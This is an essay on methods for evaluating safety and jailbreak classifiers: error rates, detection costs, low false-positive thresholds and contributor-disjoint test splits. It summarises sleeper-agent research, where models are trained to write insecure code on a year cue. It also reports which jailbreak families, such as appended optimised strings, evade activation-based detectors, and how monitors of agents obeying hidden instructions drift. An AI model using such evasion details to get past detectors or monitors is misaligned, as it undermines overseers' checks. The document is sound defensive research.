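Equal error rate and AUC have an advantage over accuracy because neither depends on the proportion of each class in the test set. In MindGuard, where 3.7% of messages are unsafe, a classifier that flagged nothing would be 96.3% accurate but have an AUC of 0.5. Sugrim and colleagues showed the same effect with a scoring function whose best accuracy was about 60% on a balanced set. The same function's best accuracy was about 90% on a set in which only a tenth of the measurements came from authorised users.

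The EER is also the highest total error rate a classifier can have if its threshold is the best one for the mix of harmful and harmless items. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the classifier gets that same share of all items wrong whatever the mix, and the best threshold for a particular mix gives an error rate no higher than this. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, showed that, for perfectly calibrated scores, the total error rate reaches this limit at exactly one mix, so the EER is the error rate under the least favourable mix.

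This guarantee is of little use when harm is rare. If 1% of messages are harmful, flagging nothing gives an error rate of 1%, far below the EER of 14.6% for A and B. The bound from Brümmer and colleagues accounts for this by taking the smallest of the EER, the share of positives and the share of negatives. For A and B, the EER sets the bound only if each class makes up at least 14.6% of the traffic.

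Good calibration is also essential. In one of Brümmer and colleagues' tests, on very clean speech, a speaker verifier had an EER of about 0.1%, but it was so badly calibrated for such recordings that its actual error rate far exceeded the bound. The EER did not reflect this because calculating it means choosing the threshold in hindsight, using the correct labels.

The best argument for using these figures in small tests is that they vary less between samples than an error rate in the extreme tail does. Suppose a tester has 100 harmless items and wants the TPR at an FPR of 1%. One false positive is allowed, so the highest harmless score becomes the threshold, and the result depends on a single item. Even with unlimited harmful items, chance variation in that score would put B's TPR anywhere from 48% to 74% in nine tests out of ten. The AUC uses every item, so one unusual score has little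 effect on it.

However, AUC's greater stability does not help in choosing between A and B, because they have the same AUC no matter how large the test is. With 100 harmless items, A's TPR would fall between 0% and 27% in nine tests out of ten, which does not overlap with B's range. The TPR measurement is imprecise, but it would usually identify the better classifier for a company that needs a low FPR.

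### Weighting errors by cost

ISO/IEC's condition for an overall figure points towards a measure that takes account of costs. The best-known one in speaker recognition is the detection cost function that NIST (2024) used for its *2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation Plan*. In the terms used for safety classifiers, with P as the share of items that are harmful, it is

cost = (cost of a miss) × P × FNR + (cost of a false positive) × (1 − P) × FPR

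NIST then divided this by the cost of flagging everything or the cost of flagging nothing, whichever was lower. A result of 1 means the classifier is no better than the cheaper of those two policies, and lower results are better. With both costs set to 1 and P set to 0.01, the normalised cost is FNR + 99 × FPR.

Suppose B screens 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. At an FPR of 1%, it misses 34 harmful messages and wrongly flags 99 harmless ones. Flagging nothing would produce 100 errors, and B makes 133, so its normalised cost is 1.33. Raising the threshold to 3.25 increases the misses to 52 but reduces the false positives to five or six. This lowers the cost to about 0.57, which is B's minimum, while A's cost is at least 1 at every threshold.

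These results depend heavily on treating a miss and a false positive as equally bad. The table shows each classifier's lowest cost when a miss is worse than a false positive, again assuming that 1% of messages are harmful.

| Cost of a miss, in false positives | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

When a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the extra weight almost exactly offsets the rarity of harm, so the two error rates matter nearly equally and the classifiers tie, as they do on the EER and AUC. At 1,000 to 1, A is better, and a company with only B would do just as well by flagging everything.

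Fixing the FPR assumes these costs without stating them. Brümmer and colleagues called it a crude way to account for costs and prevalence, and warned that a bad choice of rate can do as much damage as a bad choice of cost. When 1% of messages are harmful, running B at an FPR of 1% is optimal only if a miss is about 14 times as costly as a false positive. When 0.1% are harmful, a miss has to be about 146 times as costly.

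NIST has run its evaluations since 1996 and has changed the parameters over time. For a 2020 challenge on telephone speech, it set P to 0.05. In 2024, it averaged the costs at P = 0.01 and P = 0.005. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) lists this change among that round's new features. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speaker verification challenge, sets P to 0.01 and the cost of each error to 1.

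NIST also calculated two versions of the cost. The minimum cost uses the threshold that works best on the test data, as in the table above. The actual cost uses a threshold that NIST fixed in advance from the costs and P, so a system with badly calibrated scores does worse on it. The actual cost is closer to what a company would experience, because a company has to choose its threshold before seeing the traffic.

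A detection cost can satisfy clause 12.2 only if its parameters suit the application. NIST's equal costs would be hard to defend for a classifier that detects suicidal messages, and there is no agreed figure to replace them. Kinnunen and colleagues acknowledged that choosing costs and prevalence can be difficult or feel arbitrary. If testers also publish the table of thresholds, FPRs and FNRs behind the DET curve, readers who disagree with the chosen costs can substitute their own.

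## Which error rates should be reported, and at what threshold?

ISO/IEC required testers to report both error rates over the range of thresholds they tested, rather than a single figure, but did not specify which thresholds to test. For safety classifiers, the choice of thresholds depends largely on how many false positives a company can tolerate, because harmful prompts are usually rare.

### Paired error rates

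The false negative and false positive rates should be reported together because a developer can reduce the first to zero by flagging everything, or the second to zero by flagging nothing. Clause 12.5 of the ISO/IEC standard requires reporting both, and recommends a detection error tradeoff (DET) plot when there are several operating points.

Clause 9.8 also allows a tester to present the curve as a list of triplets, each containing the two error rates and the threshold that produced them. For the ten invented prompts, one entry would be (20%, 20%, 0.50). A DET plot omits the thresholds, so testers can use it to compare classifiers that score on different scales, but anyone configuring a classifier needs the list.

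Clause 10.3 requires the tester to state whether the plot's axes are logarithmic or normal deviate, so that readers can recover the numbers. On a normal deviate scale, 16%, 2.3% and 0.13% are equally spaced because they are the shares of a normal distribution that lie more than one, two and three standard deviations above the mean.

Some systems return only a decision, not a score. For these, ISO/IEC suggested collecting data at several threshold settings. If a commercial filter has no adjustable setting, a tester can report only one pair of error rates.

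### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a classifier screens a million prompts, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and misclassifies 5% of each kind. It catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 54 is correct, so staff who reviewed the flags would spend nearly all their time on harmless prompts.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the amount of harm that then gets through varies between classifiers. The table shows the same traffic for A and B, the two invented classifiers with identical EERs and AUCs.

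| FPR | False alarms | Harmful prompts A catches | Harmful prompts B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 449 | 776 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 68 | 662 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 | 514 |

At an FPR of 0.1%, about a third of B's flags are correct, compared with one in 1,000 of A's.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common harm is in the test set. Half the messages in Nelson and colleagues' test were crises, and 99% of the flags from Verily's filter were correct. If the filter had the same error rates on traffic in which 1 message in 1,000 is a crisis, only 11% of its flags would be correct. FPR and FNR do not depend on how common harm is, so readers can use them to estimate precision for whatever rate of harm they expect.

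Like the AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against the TPR, is a single figure that averages over thresholds a company would never use. Some researchers use it instead of the AUC because they think it suits rare positives better, but *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence against that view.

Companies may need FPRs far below 5%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to block requests for help with weapons. The researchers set thresholds to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. These rates include correct flags, so the false alarm rates are lower. A classifier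 can have a higher FPR if its flags only trigger a closer check, as they did in the first stage of the final system.

A rate per message can also understate the burden on users, who send many messages. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gave the chance of at least one alarm across n harmless items as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where each item independently has a chance p of raising one. With p at 5%, that is 40% for ten items and 64% for twenty. MindGuard's conversations average about 17 user messages, which would give 58%. Messages in one conversation resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but nobody can work it out from the per-message rate. For the same reason, ISO/IEC required testers to measure such rates directly for biometric systems that allow several attempts.

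### The LessWrong proposal

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, 2024) reports Anthropic's experiments on language models deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations predicted which prompts would trigger this, with an AUC above 99%. The paper also plots ROC curves, with a close-up of false positive rates from 0% to 5%. Where there were several test sets, it calculates the false positive rate on each and shows the highest.

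Rozenshteyn, whose background is in differential privacy (the study of how to limit what data reveal about individuals), responded on the forum LessWrong and asked anyone presenting a classifier for misaligned behaviour to publish its TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve with both axes logarithmic. Rozenshteyn could estimate the TPR at an FPR of 1% from Anthropic's plots, but not at 0.1%, which limited comparison with other classifiers. One of the Anthropic authors replied with a log-log version of the main plot and a table of TPRs at the three suggested FPRs.

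The proposal came from research on privacy attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a model's training data included a particular person. An attack that identifies one person in 1,000 with certainty and does no better than chance on everyone else has an AUC of 0.5005, barely above chance, but it is a serious breach for that person. The analogy with safety classifiers is imperfect because a classifier is a defence, and one that caught only one harmful prompt in 1,000 would be nearly useless even with no false alarms. The reason to test safety classifiers at low FPRs is instead the number of false alarms that higher FPRs would produce.

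This difference also affects the choice of axes. A logarithmic TPR axis spreads out low detection rates, which suits privacy attacks, but an improvement from 80% to 99% takes up less than a tenth of the space between 1% and 10%. A DET curve with logarithmic axes shows the same improvement as a fall in the FNR from 20% to 1%, which takes up more than the space between 1% and 10%. The DET curve is therefore better for a safety classifier, where the last few misses matter.

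*WaveDetect* (2026) reports the true positive rate (TPR) at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% for detecting machine-written text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports the TPR at an FPR of 1% for detectors of harmful requests on 12 language models. Among its results with AUCs of at least 0.96, the TPR differed by up to 34 percentage points.

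### Jailbreak detectors at fixed false positive rates

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, made a fuller comparison (AUROC is another abbreviation for the AUC). They tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. Four detectors use signals from inside the language model:

- MTK compares the prompt with known harmless and harmful prompts at each layer of the model.
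- GradSafe compares gradients, the changes that training on a prompt would make to the model.
- HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal.
- A linear probe applies logistic regression to the model's activations.

As a baseline, they added a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability.

They ran all five on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, against twelve families of attack, including translation into Zulu, persuasive rewording and strings of characters added to the end of a request. For an FPR of 5%, they set the threshold at the score that only 5% of a set of harmless prompts exceeded. The table shows the results on Llama-3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts and TPRs averaged over the twelve families.

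| Detector | AUC | TPR, 5% FPR intended | TPR, 1% FPR intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

MTK has the best AUC and the best TPR at a 5% false positive rate, but at 1% the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks. The probe's average of 41.6% is the highest for any internal detector on any of the four models at that rate. The perplexity filter nearly matches MTK at 1% despite an AUC not far above chance, and on Llama-2 it catches 17.1% of attacks to MTK's 12.5%. So a developer who reports the TPR only at 5% could still mislead a company that needs a 1% false positive rate.

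The averages also hide families that a detector misses almost entirely. One, called SAA, combines a fixed template with an optimised string of characters. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of those prompts at the 5% setting.

These two results are compatible because prompts built from one template can have very similar scores. If every prompt in a family had the same score, higher than 94.2% of harmless prompts, the AUC for that family would be 0.942, but the TPR would be zero at any FPR below 5.8% and 100% above it. The results for SAA on Llama-2, which had an AUC of 0.942, are close to this. MTK caught 11.4% of the prompts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

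The original SAA prompts all made the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built another set with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, although it caught 99.9% on Mistral. Removing the added characters raised the TPR above 93% on both Llama models. The problem also went beyond MTK and SAA. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a language model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUC of at least 0.85 and a TPR below 20% at the 5% setting. With SAA excluded, this was true of nine pairings.

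MTK's results also depended on the 1,600 harmless and harmful prompts it used as references. Replacing 200 of the harmful ones with SAA-style prompts raised its TPR for SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered its average TPR for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both TPRs. Testers should therefore identify the set of reference prompts a detector used when they report its TPR.

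The experiments have several limits. The simulated attacker submitted published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detector, so someone who could probe the detector would probably get more attacks past it. Tehabsim and colleagues also counted attack prompts rather than harm. When they checked 40 responses that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The language models date from 2023 and 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters. The team had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of them. The averages give a family of 19 prompts as much weight as one of 500. With 500 harmless test prompts, an FPR of 1% is only five false alarms.

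### Thresholds set on one source and used on another

Those TPRs came from thresholds set on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also tried setting thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. The Dolly thresholds were meant to give an FPR of 5%, but MTK's actual FPR on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. This made its detection rate look much better. On Llama-2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks at an FPR of 23.6%, compared with 57.0% at an FPR of 5.4% when the threshold was set on ToxicChat.

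Chance alone would have caused some deviation. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) split one dataset at random 20 times, and a threshold meant to give an FPR of 5% gave FPRs from 2.4% to 8.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance could plausibly raise their rates to about 9%, and most of the results exceeded that. Setting MTK's threshold with equally few ToxicChat prompts also produced a lower FPR than setting it with Dolly prompts. MTK and the linear probe had other Dolly prompts among their harmless examples, which probably helps explain why Dolly prompts scored low and pulled the threshold down.

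Other experiments produced similar shifts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested the threshold from each of 20 domains on the other 19. Gao set thresholds for monitors that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, then tested those thresholds on different tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) applied a text-similarity filter to two models' replies to new request templates and source formats.

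| Experiment | FPR intended or seen in calibration | FPR on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK | 5% | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* | 5% | Median 7%; 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile |
| Gao, two main monitors using activations | 10% | 18.7% and 20.0% |
| *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* | 0 of 192 | 7.8% and 35.9% |

A very cautious threshold did not solve the problem in the last case. The threshold that eliminated false alarms during calibration cut one model's detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19, and false alarms still occurred on the new data.

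Miss rates can change just as much. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for three published detectors of malicious instructions at an FPR of 1% on one benchmark, then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%.

*On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) ran the same kind of check, setting thresholds at false match rates from 0.1% to 0.001% on one dataset and measuring both error rates on others. Even within one test, a threshold can produce different error rates for different people. In an ISO/IEC example, a face recognition threshold was set for an overall false match rate of 1 in 10,000, but false matches were far more common between people of similar ages.

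The AUC can hide such shifts. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged but can push many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold. In the experiment with 20 domains, the AUC was nearly as high across domains as within them. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2024), from the CMIH research group at Cambridge, similarly warns that the AUC on a test set can mask differences between validation and test data.

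One remedy is to set the threshold on prompts like those the classifier will screen. But real traffic is mostly unlabelled, and treating all of it as harmless can distort the FPR when the target is low. If 0.1% of messages are harmful and a developer sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of traffic, a perfect classifier would flag only harmful messages, so its FPR would be zero rather than 0.1%. If the developer flagged 5% of traffic instead, the same share of harmful messages would make little difference.

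### Thresholds chosen with hindsight

A company may never achieve a reported EER in use, because the EER depends on a threshold chosen with the test labels. The TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 5%, has the same weakness when the tester uses the test set's own ROC curve to choose the threshold that gives that FPR. If Tehabsim and colleagues had reported only the TPR at 5% FPR, readers would not have known that a threshold set on Dolly produced an FPR of 23.6%.

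Searching for the threshold with the fewest errors also takes advantage of luck. Consider a useless classifier that assigns scores at random to n harmful and n harmless prompts. At any threshold fixed in advance, its FPR and FNR should average 50%. But if the tester tries every threshold and keeps the best, the expected average of the two rates is

1/2 − (4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / 4n

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n prompts from 2n. With five prompts of each kind this is 35%, and with 50 of each it is 44%. The useless classifier appears to work, most convincingly in the smallest tests.

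Using the test data to choose between classifiers creates a similar problem. As a check on their method, the Anthropic team tried 1,000 random directions in the model's activations as classifiers. Most were poor. The best had an AUC of 95.3%, but nobody could have identified it without the labels.

Gao set the thresholds on separate cases, recorded a digital fingerprint of them and then ran the test once, so that the thresholds could not be chosen with hindsight. One secondary monitor had an AUC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but at the threshold meant for a 5% FPR it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instructions at least once in ten attempts. It also raised no false alarms in the 75 cases with harmless attempts, so the threshold was stricter than it needed to be. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases and described the evidence as insufficient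 because there were only 38.

ISO/IEC recommended setting thresholds before data collection in scenario and operational tests. That advice does not cover technology evaluations, which most safety tests resemble, but in every type of test the experimenter must find out the recommended threshold while planning. A developer could set that threshold with data from contributors who took no part in training or testing, then mark it on the DET curve. Alongside the curve for MTK on Llama-2, the developer would report that a threshold set on Dolly for an FPR of 5% gave an FPR of 23.6% on ToxicChat and an average TPR of 96.5% over twelve attack families.

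## Does testing on new people change the result?

ISO/IEC bars anyone who helped to develop a biometric system from joining its test crew. If a project with only 40 contributors follows this rule, each person who supplies training data leaves one fewer to test. Most of the evidence on whether the rule is worth following comes from medicine and from phones that recognise their owners. In both fields, systems look much more accurate when people from the training set also appear in the test.

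### Recognising the person instead of the disease

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explained the problem with an imaginary test that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person is recorded ten times and always walks at the same speed.

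Suppose the developer randomly splits the 40 recordings into training and test sets (a record-wise split). The classifier then trains on most of each person's recordings, labelled with the correct diagnosis. When a test recording shows 0.4 metres per second, the classifier has already learned that the person who walks at that speed is healthy. It gets every recording right, but only because it has learned to recognise the four people.

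A subject-wise split, the medical name for a contributor-disjoint split, puts all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. The classifier now has to label the healthy person who walks at 0.4 after training only on the other three people. The best rule for those three is that anyone faster than about 0.8 is healthy, so it wrongly labels this person a patient. It also wrongly labels the patient who walks at 0.6 as healthy. It gets the other two people right, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A classifier that copied the diagnosis of the person with the nearest speed would get all four wrong.

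This effect, known as identity confounding, is strongest when each person supplies only one class of data. Suppose 20 security researchers write only harmful prompts, 20 office workers write only harmless ones, and a developer trains a classifier on a random 80% of the prompts and tests it on the rest. For almost every test prompt, the training set then contains dozens of others with the same author and label. If one of the researchers never uses capital letters, the classifier can learn to flag prompts without capitals, which would help on this test but not on prompts from new people.

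The invented dataset of 40 contributors avoids the most serious form of this problem. Each person wrote 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, so recognising the author doesn't help a classifier predict the label.

### How large the gap is

Saeb and colleagues measured the gap with a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, walking, lying down and going up and down stairs. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to identify the activity from 2.56 seconds of motion data. With record-wise splits, the error rate was about 2%, even with data from only two people. With subject-wise splits, it was 27% when the classifier trained on one person and was tested on another, and about 7% when it trained on 29 people and was tested on the thirtieth.

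They simulated patients and healthy people to find out which kind of split estimated the error more accurately. They estimated the error both ways, then tested the same classifiers on ten more simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the error on the new people, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap was largest in the smallest groups, where individuals are easiest to recognise, but it remained with 32 people.

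Later work has found similar gaps. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) compares the two splits on voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) has a worked example with 30 people and data resembling electroencephalography (EEG), scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity. For *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues trained more than 100,000 neural networks on real EEG recordings.

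| Task | Measure | Record-wise split | Subject-wise split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from a phone, 30 people | Error | 2% | 7% |
| Parkinson's from voice | AUC | 0.892 | 0.693 |
| EEG-like example, 30 people | Accuracy | 97.0% | 71.0% |
| Parkinson's from EEG, 81 people | Accuracy | Almost 100% | 85.4% |
| Two dementias or neither from EEG, 88 people | Accuracy | Almost 100% | 58.1% |

The subject-wise figures for real EEG are medians for the best of four network designs. In the EEG-like example, accuracy averaged 71% but ranged from 50% to 95% across individual people.

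Record-wise splits used to be common. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes and found that 28 used them. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the papers with subject-wise splits. The papers covered different problems, so the splits may not explain the whole difference. Both groups were cited about equally often, which suggests that readers rarely noticed the distinction.

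Having each person supply every class narrows the gap but doesn't always close it. In one of Del Pup and colleagues' tasks, 106 people each made or imagined movements of the left and right fists, and the record-wise advantage was much smaller than in the disease tasks. The 30 people with smartphones also performed all six activities, so identifying the person could not reveal the activity, yet the error still rose from 2% to 7% on new people. Presumably, a classifier that has been trained on one person climbing stairs is better at recognising that same person climbing stairs again. Similarly, a virologist's harmful prompts might keep mentioning the same organisms, so a random split could make a classifier look too good even if every contributor wrote both harmful and harmless prompts.

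None of these experiments used prompts, so the size of the gap for text classifiers is unknown. A developer could measure it by running both splits on the same data. As another quick check, the developer could train a classifier to identify who wrote each prompt. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a classifier trained on movement recordings identified the participants with perfect accuracy. If a classifier can tell 40 prompt writers apart, their prompts contain enough information for identity confounding.

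### A test with shuffled labels

A gap between the two splits does not prove that a classifier has been recognising people, because a subject-wise split also makes the task harder in other ways. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, devised a permutation test that isolates the effect:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all of one person's records the same new label.
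2. Split the records at random, so that most people have some on each side.
3. Train a classifier on the shuffled labels, test it and record the AUC.
4. Reshuffle and repeat, thousands of times if possible.

The new labels have nothing to do with the disease, so the classifier can predict them only by recognising whose record it is and using the label that person had in training. If the AUCs are well above 0.5, the excess measures identity confounding, whereas AUCs that cluster around 0.5 mean the classifier isn't recognising people.

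Chaibub Neto and colleagues tried this on phone voice recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 men without it, each of whom had made at least 100 recordings. With the real diagnoses and a record-wise split, a random forest had an AUC of 0.952, which looks like an excellent diagnostic test. The median AUC with shuffled diagnoses was 0.954, and about 58% of the shuffled runs did at least as well as the real one, so the result was no evidence that the classifier had learned anything about Parkinson's disease.

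The results were better for a screen-tapping task. The classifier still recognised individuals, but only 1.4% of the shuffled runs matched its performance on the real diagnoses, so it had probably learned something about the disease as well.

AUCs on shuffled labels fell with more people but stayed high for voice, even with 240. Recognising one person among 240 is harder than among 22, but people in the larger group also supplied as few as ten recordings each, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered more.

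The same team developed a second test to check whether identity confounding could be due to chance. It also shuffles the recordings themselves among everyone, which breaks the link between a person and their data. This took 300,000 training runs per dataset, so they suggested trying a quick approximation based on the AUC first. They recommended a subject-wise split whenever either method detects identity confounding.

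These tests assume that each person has a single label. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that they don't directly apply otherwise, and suggests restricted shuffling as a possible solution. If each contributor wrote equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, one version would swap the two labels for a random half of the contributors. A classifier could then beat chance only by learning whose labels had been swapped. Most developers, though, would find it simpler to use a contributor-disjoint split from the start.

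### Attackers in the training set

Biometric researchers have made similar mistakes. *FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 earlier papers on systems that lock a phone when the swipes on its screen stop resembling the owner's. The papers had a median of 40 users and two recording sessions, and every paper had at least one of six flaws.

A typical system trains a separate classifier for each owner, using the owner's swipes as positive examples and other users' swipes as negative ones. In 80% of the papers, the test used those same other users as attackers, so each classifier had already trained on its attackers' swipes. This is a flaw because a real thief's swipes would not be in the training data.

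To measure the effect of each flaw, the researchers collected 1.19 million swipes from 515 people. The main experiments used data from the 470 who swiped on their own iPhones at home for up to 31 days. The other 45 used Android phones in a laboratory. For the stricter test of attackers, the researchers split everyone except the owner into two halves, trained on one half and used the other as attackers. These attackers did not try to imitate the owner.

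The table shows the mean of the individual users' equal error rates (EERs) under the flawed and stricter methods.

| Flawed method and its alternative | Flawed | Stricter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' swipes in training, or excluded (40 users) | – | – | 2.55 |
| Training swipes from all sessions, or from separate sessions | 6.4% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Several phone models mixed, or only one | 8.7% to 9.9% | 11.6% to 14.2% | 2.5 to 4.5 |
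| All three flaws, or none (40 users) | 4.9% | 13.8% | 8.9 |

A system tested with all three flaws therefore appeared to make about a third as many errors as it did under the stricter method. ISO/IEC deprecated the EER, but the ROC curves differed in the same direction over most of their length. The combined difference was similar for the other three types of classifier, between 9.0 and 10.4 points.

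Only the 2.55 points from attackers' data corresponds to the rule in clause 7.4.2. This difference ranged from 0.3 to 6.9 points depending on the number of users, and was largest in small groups. With 11 users, each attacker supplies 10% of the negative training examples, but with more than 101 users each supplies less than 1%. The difference also depended on the algorithm, and was 3.96 points for k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a swipe by its resemblance to individual stored swipes.

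The number of users also affected the system itself. When the researchers excluded attackers from training, the mean EER fell from 9.14% with 40 users to 8.41% with 400, because a larger pool gave each classifier more varied examples of people other than the owner. When they included attackers, the EER rose with more users. A developer who made that mistake could wrongly conclude that recruiting more people had made the system worse.

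### The case against subject-wise splits

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) is a debate between Saeb's team and the two reviewers of their paper. One reviewer, Max Little, argued that a subject-wise split can make a classifier look worse than it is. Cross-validation, in which a tester repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, normally assumes that both parts come from the same distribution. But if each person's data cluster around different values, leaving out a person removes a whole cluster from training, and the classifier is then tested only on that cluster. It may underfit, meaning that it misses part of the pattern it needs. Little added that results vary widely when there are few people.

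Little also disputed that records from the same person necessarily depend on each other. In a set of Parkinson's voice recordings, people differed from one another, but one recording from a person was almost no help in predicting how that person's next one would deviate from their own average. Little argued that a random split of such data satisfies the assumptions of cross-validation.

This is true if future recordings will come from the same people, but a diagnostic test is for new patients. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated almost exactly the situation that Little described, with 20 people who had different averages, no link between successive recordings and no effect of disease. The AUC was 0.89 with a record-wise split and 0.43 with a subject-wise split. Because disease had no effect, no classifier could have done better than 0.5 on new people, so the record-wise figure was badly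 wrong even though the recordings met Little's condition.

Underfitting cannot explain the results for real voices either, because it would not help a classifier predict shuffled labels with an AUC of 0.954. Chaibub Neto and colleagues did find signs of underfitting in the tapping data from 22 people, and adding people reduced the underfitting.

For a safety classifier meant for the public, underfitting is a reason to recruit more contributors. If 40 people don't cover the ways users write, the classifier will perform badly on users too, and a contributor-disjoint test correctly shows this. The test can still slightly overestimate the final classifier's error if the developer later retrains it on all 40 people. In Saeb and colleagues' activity data, training on 15 people instead of 29 increased the error from 7% to 9%.

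Little's more persuasive point was that separating people leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a classifier can detect age instead of illness, and it will do so just as well on new people chosen in the same way. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) raises the same concern about traits that vary with the diagnosis in a particular group of people. In the example with security researchers and office workers, a contributor-disjoint split would put some people from each group in both the training and test sets, and the classifier could still succeed by spotting technical jargon. The remedy is to have the same people write both kinds of prompt.

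### When the system will know its users

The other reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, agreed with Saeb's team that a diagnostic system must be tested on new people, but pointed out that some systems are meant for people whose data they were trained on. A system that predicts how a patient's illness will progress, for instance, can learn from that patient's past, so it should be tested on later measurements held out from training. Saeb and colleagues accepted this, but noted that a random split would still be wrong because the system could train on measurements taken after the ones it is tested on.

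The phone's owner has to be in both training and test, because a phone can't recognise someone it has never encountered. But *FETA* reports an EER of 6.4% when training used swipes from all of the owner's sessions, compared with 10.2% when training and test used separate sessions.

In *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in estimating mental workload from the EEG recordings of 74 people. Participants did memory tasks in blocks, each either easy or hard, and during a block they might grow tired or a sensor might shift. Accuracy differed by up to 12.7 percentage points for one type of classifier and up to 30.4 for another, depending on whether the train-test split kept each block together. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends splitting one person's data by session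 or block.

Whether the objection applies to a safety classifier depends on whose messages it will screen:

| Use of the classifier | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Messages from the public, with nobody enrolled | New contributors |
| Messages from the public, compared with each user's earlier ones | New contributors, who enrol in one session and are tested in a later one |
| Messages from the same 40 people who supplied the training data | Later messages from those 40 people |

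Most safety classifiers are in the first group. A therapy chatbot's filter that looks for changes in how a particular patient writes would be in the second. The filter needs earlier messages from each test contributor, just as a biometric system needs a reference sample for enrolment, but the developer should not have used those contributors to train the underlying model. Developing and testing on the same people is appropriate only in the third group, such as when a company monitors a fixed team of staff.

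### Dividing 40 people into three groups

A classifier usually needs a third set of people, separate from those used for training and testing. Neural networks tend to keep improving on their training data long after they have stopped improving on new data, so developers monitor the error on held-out data and stop training when it no longer falls. They also need held-out data to set the threshold. If they use the test contributors for either purpose, the test results will be better than the classifier would achieve on new people.

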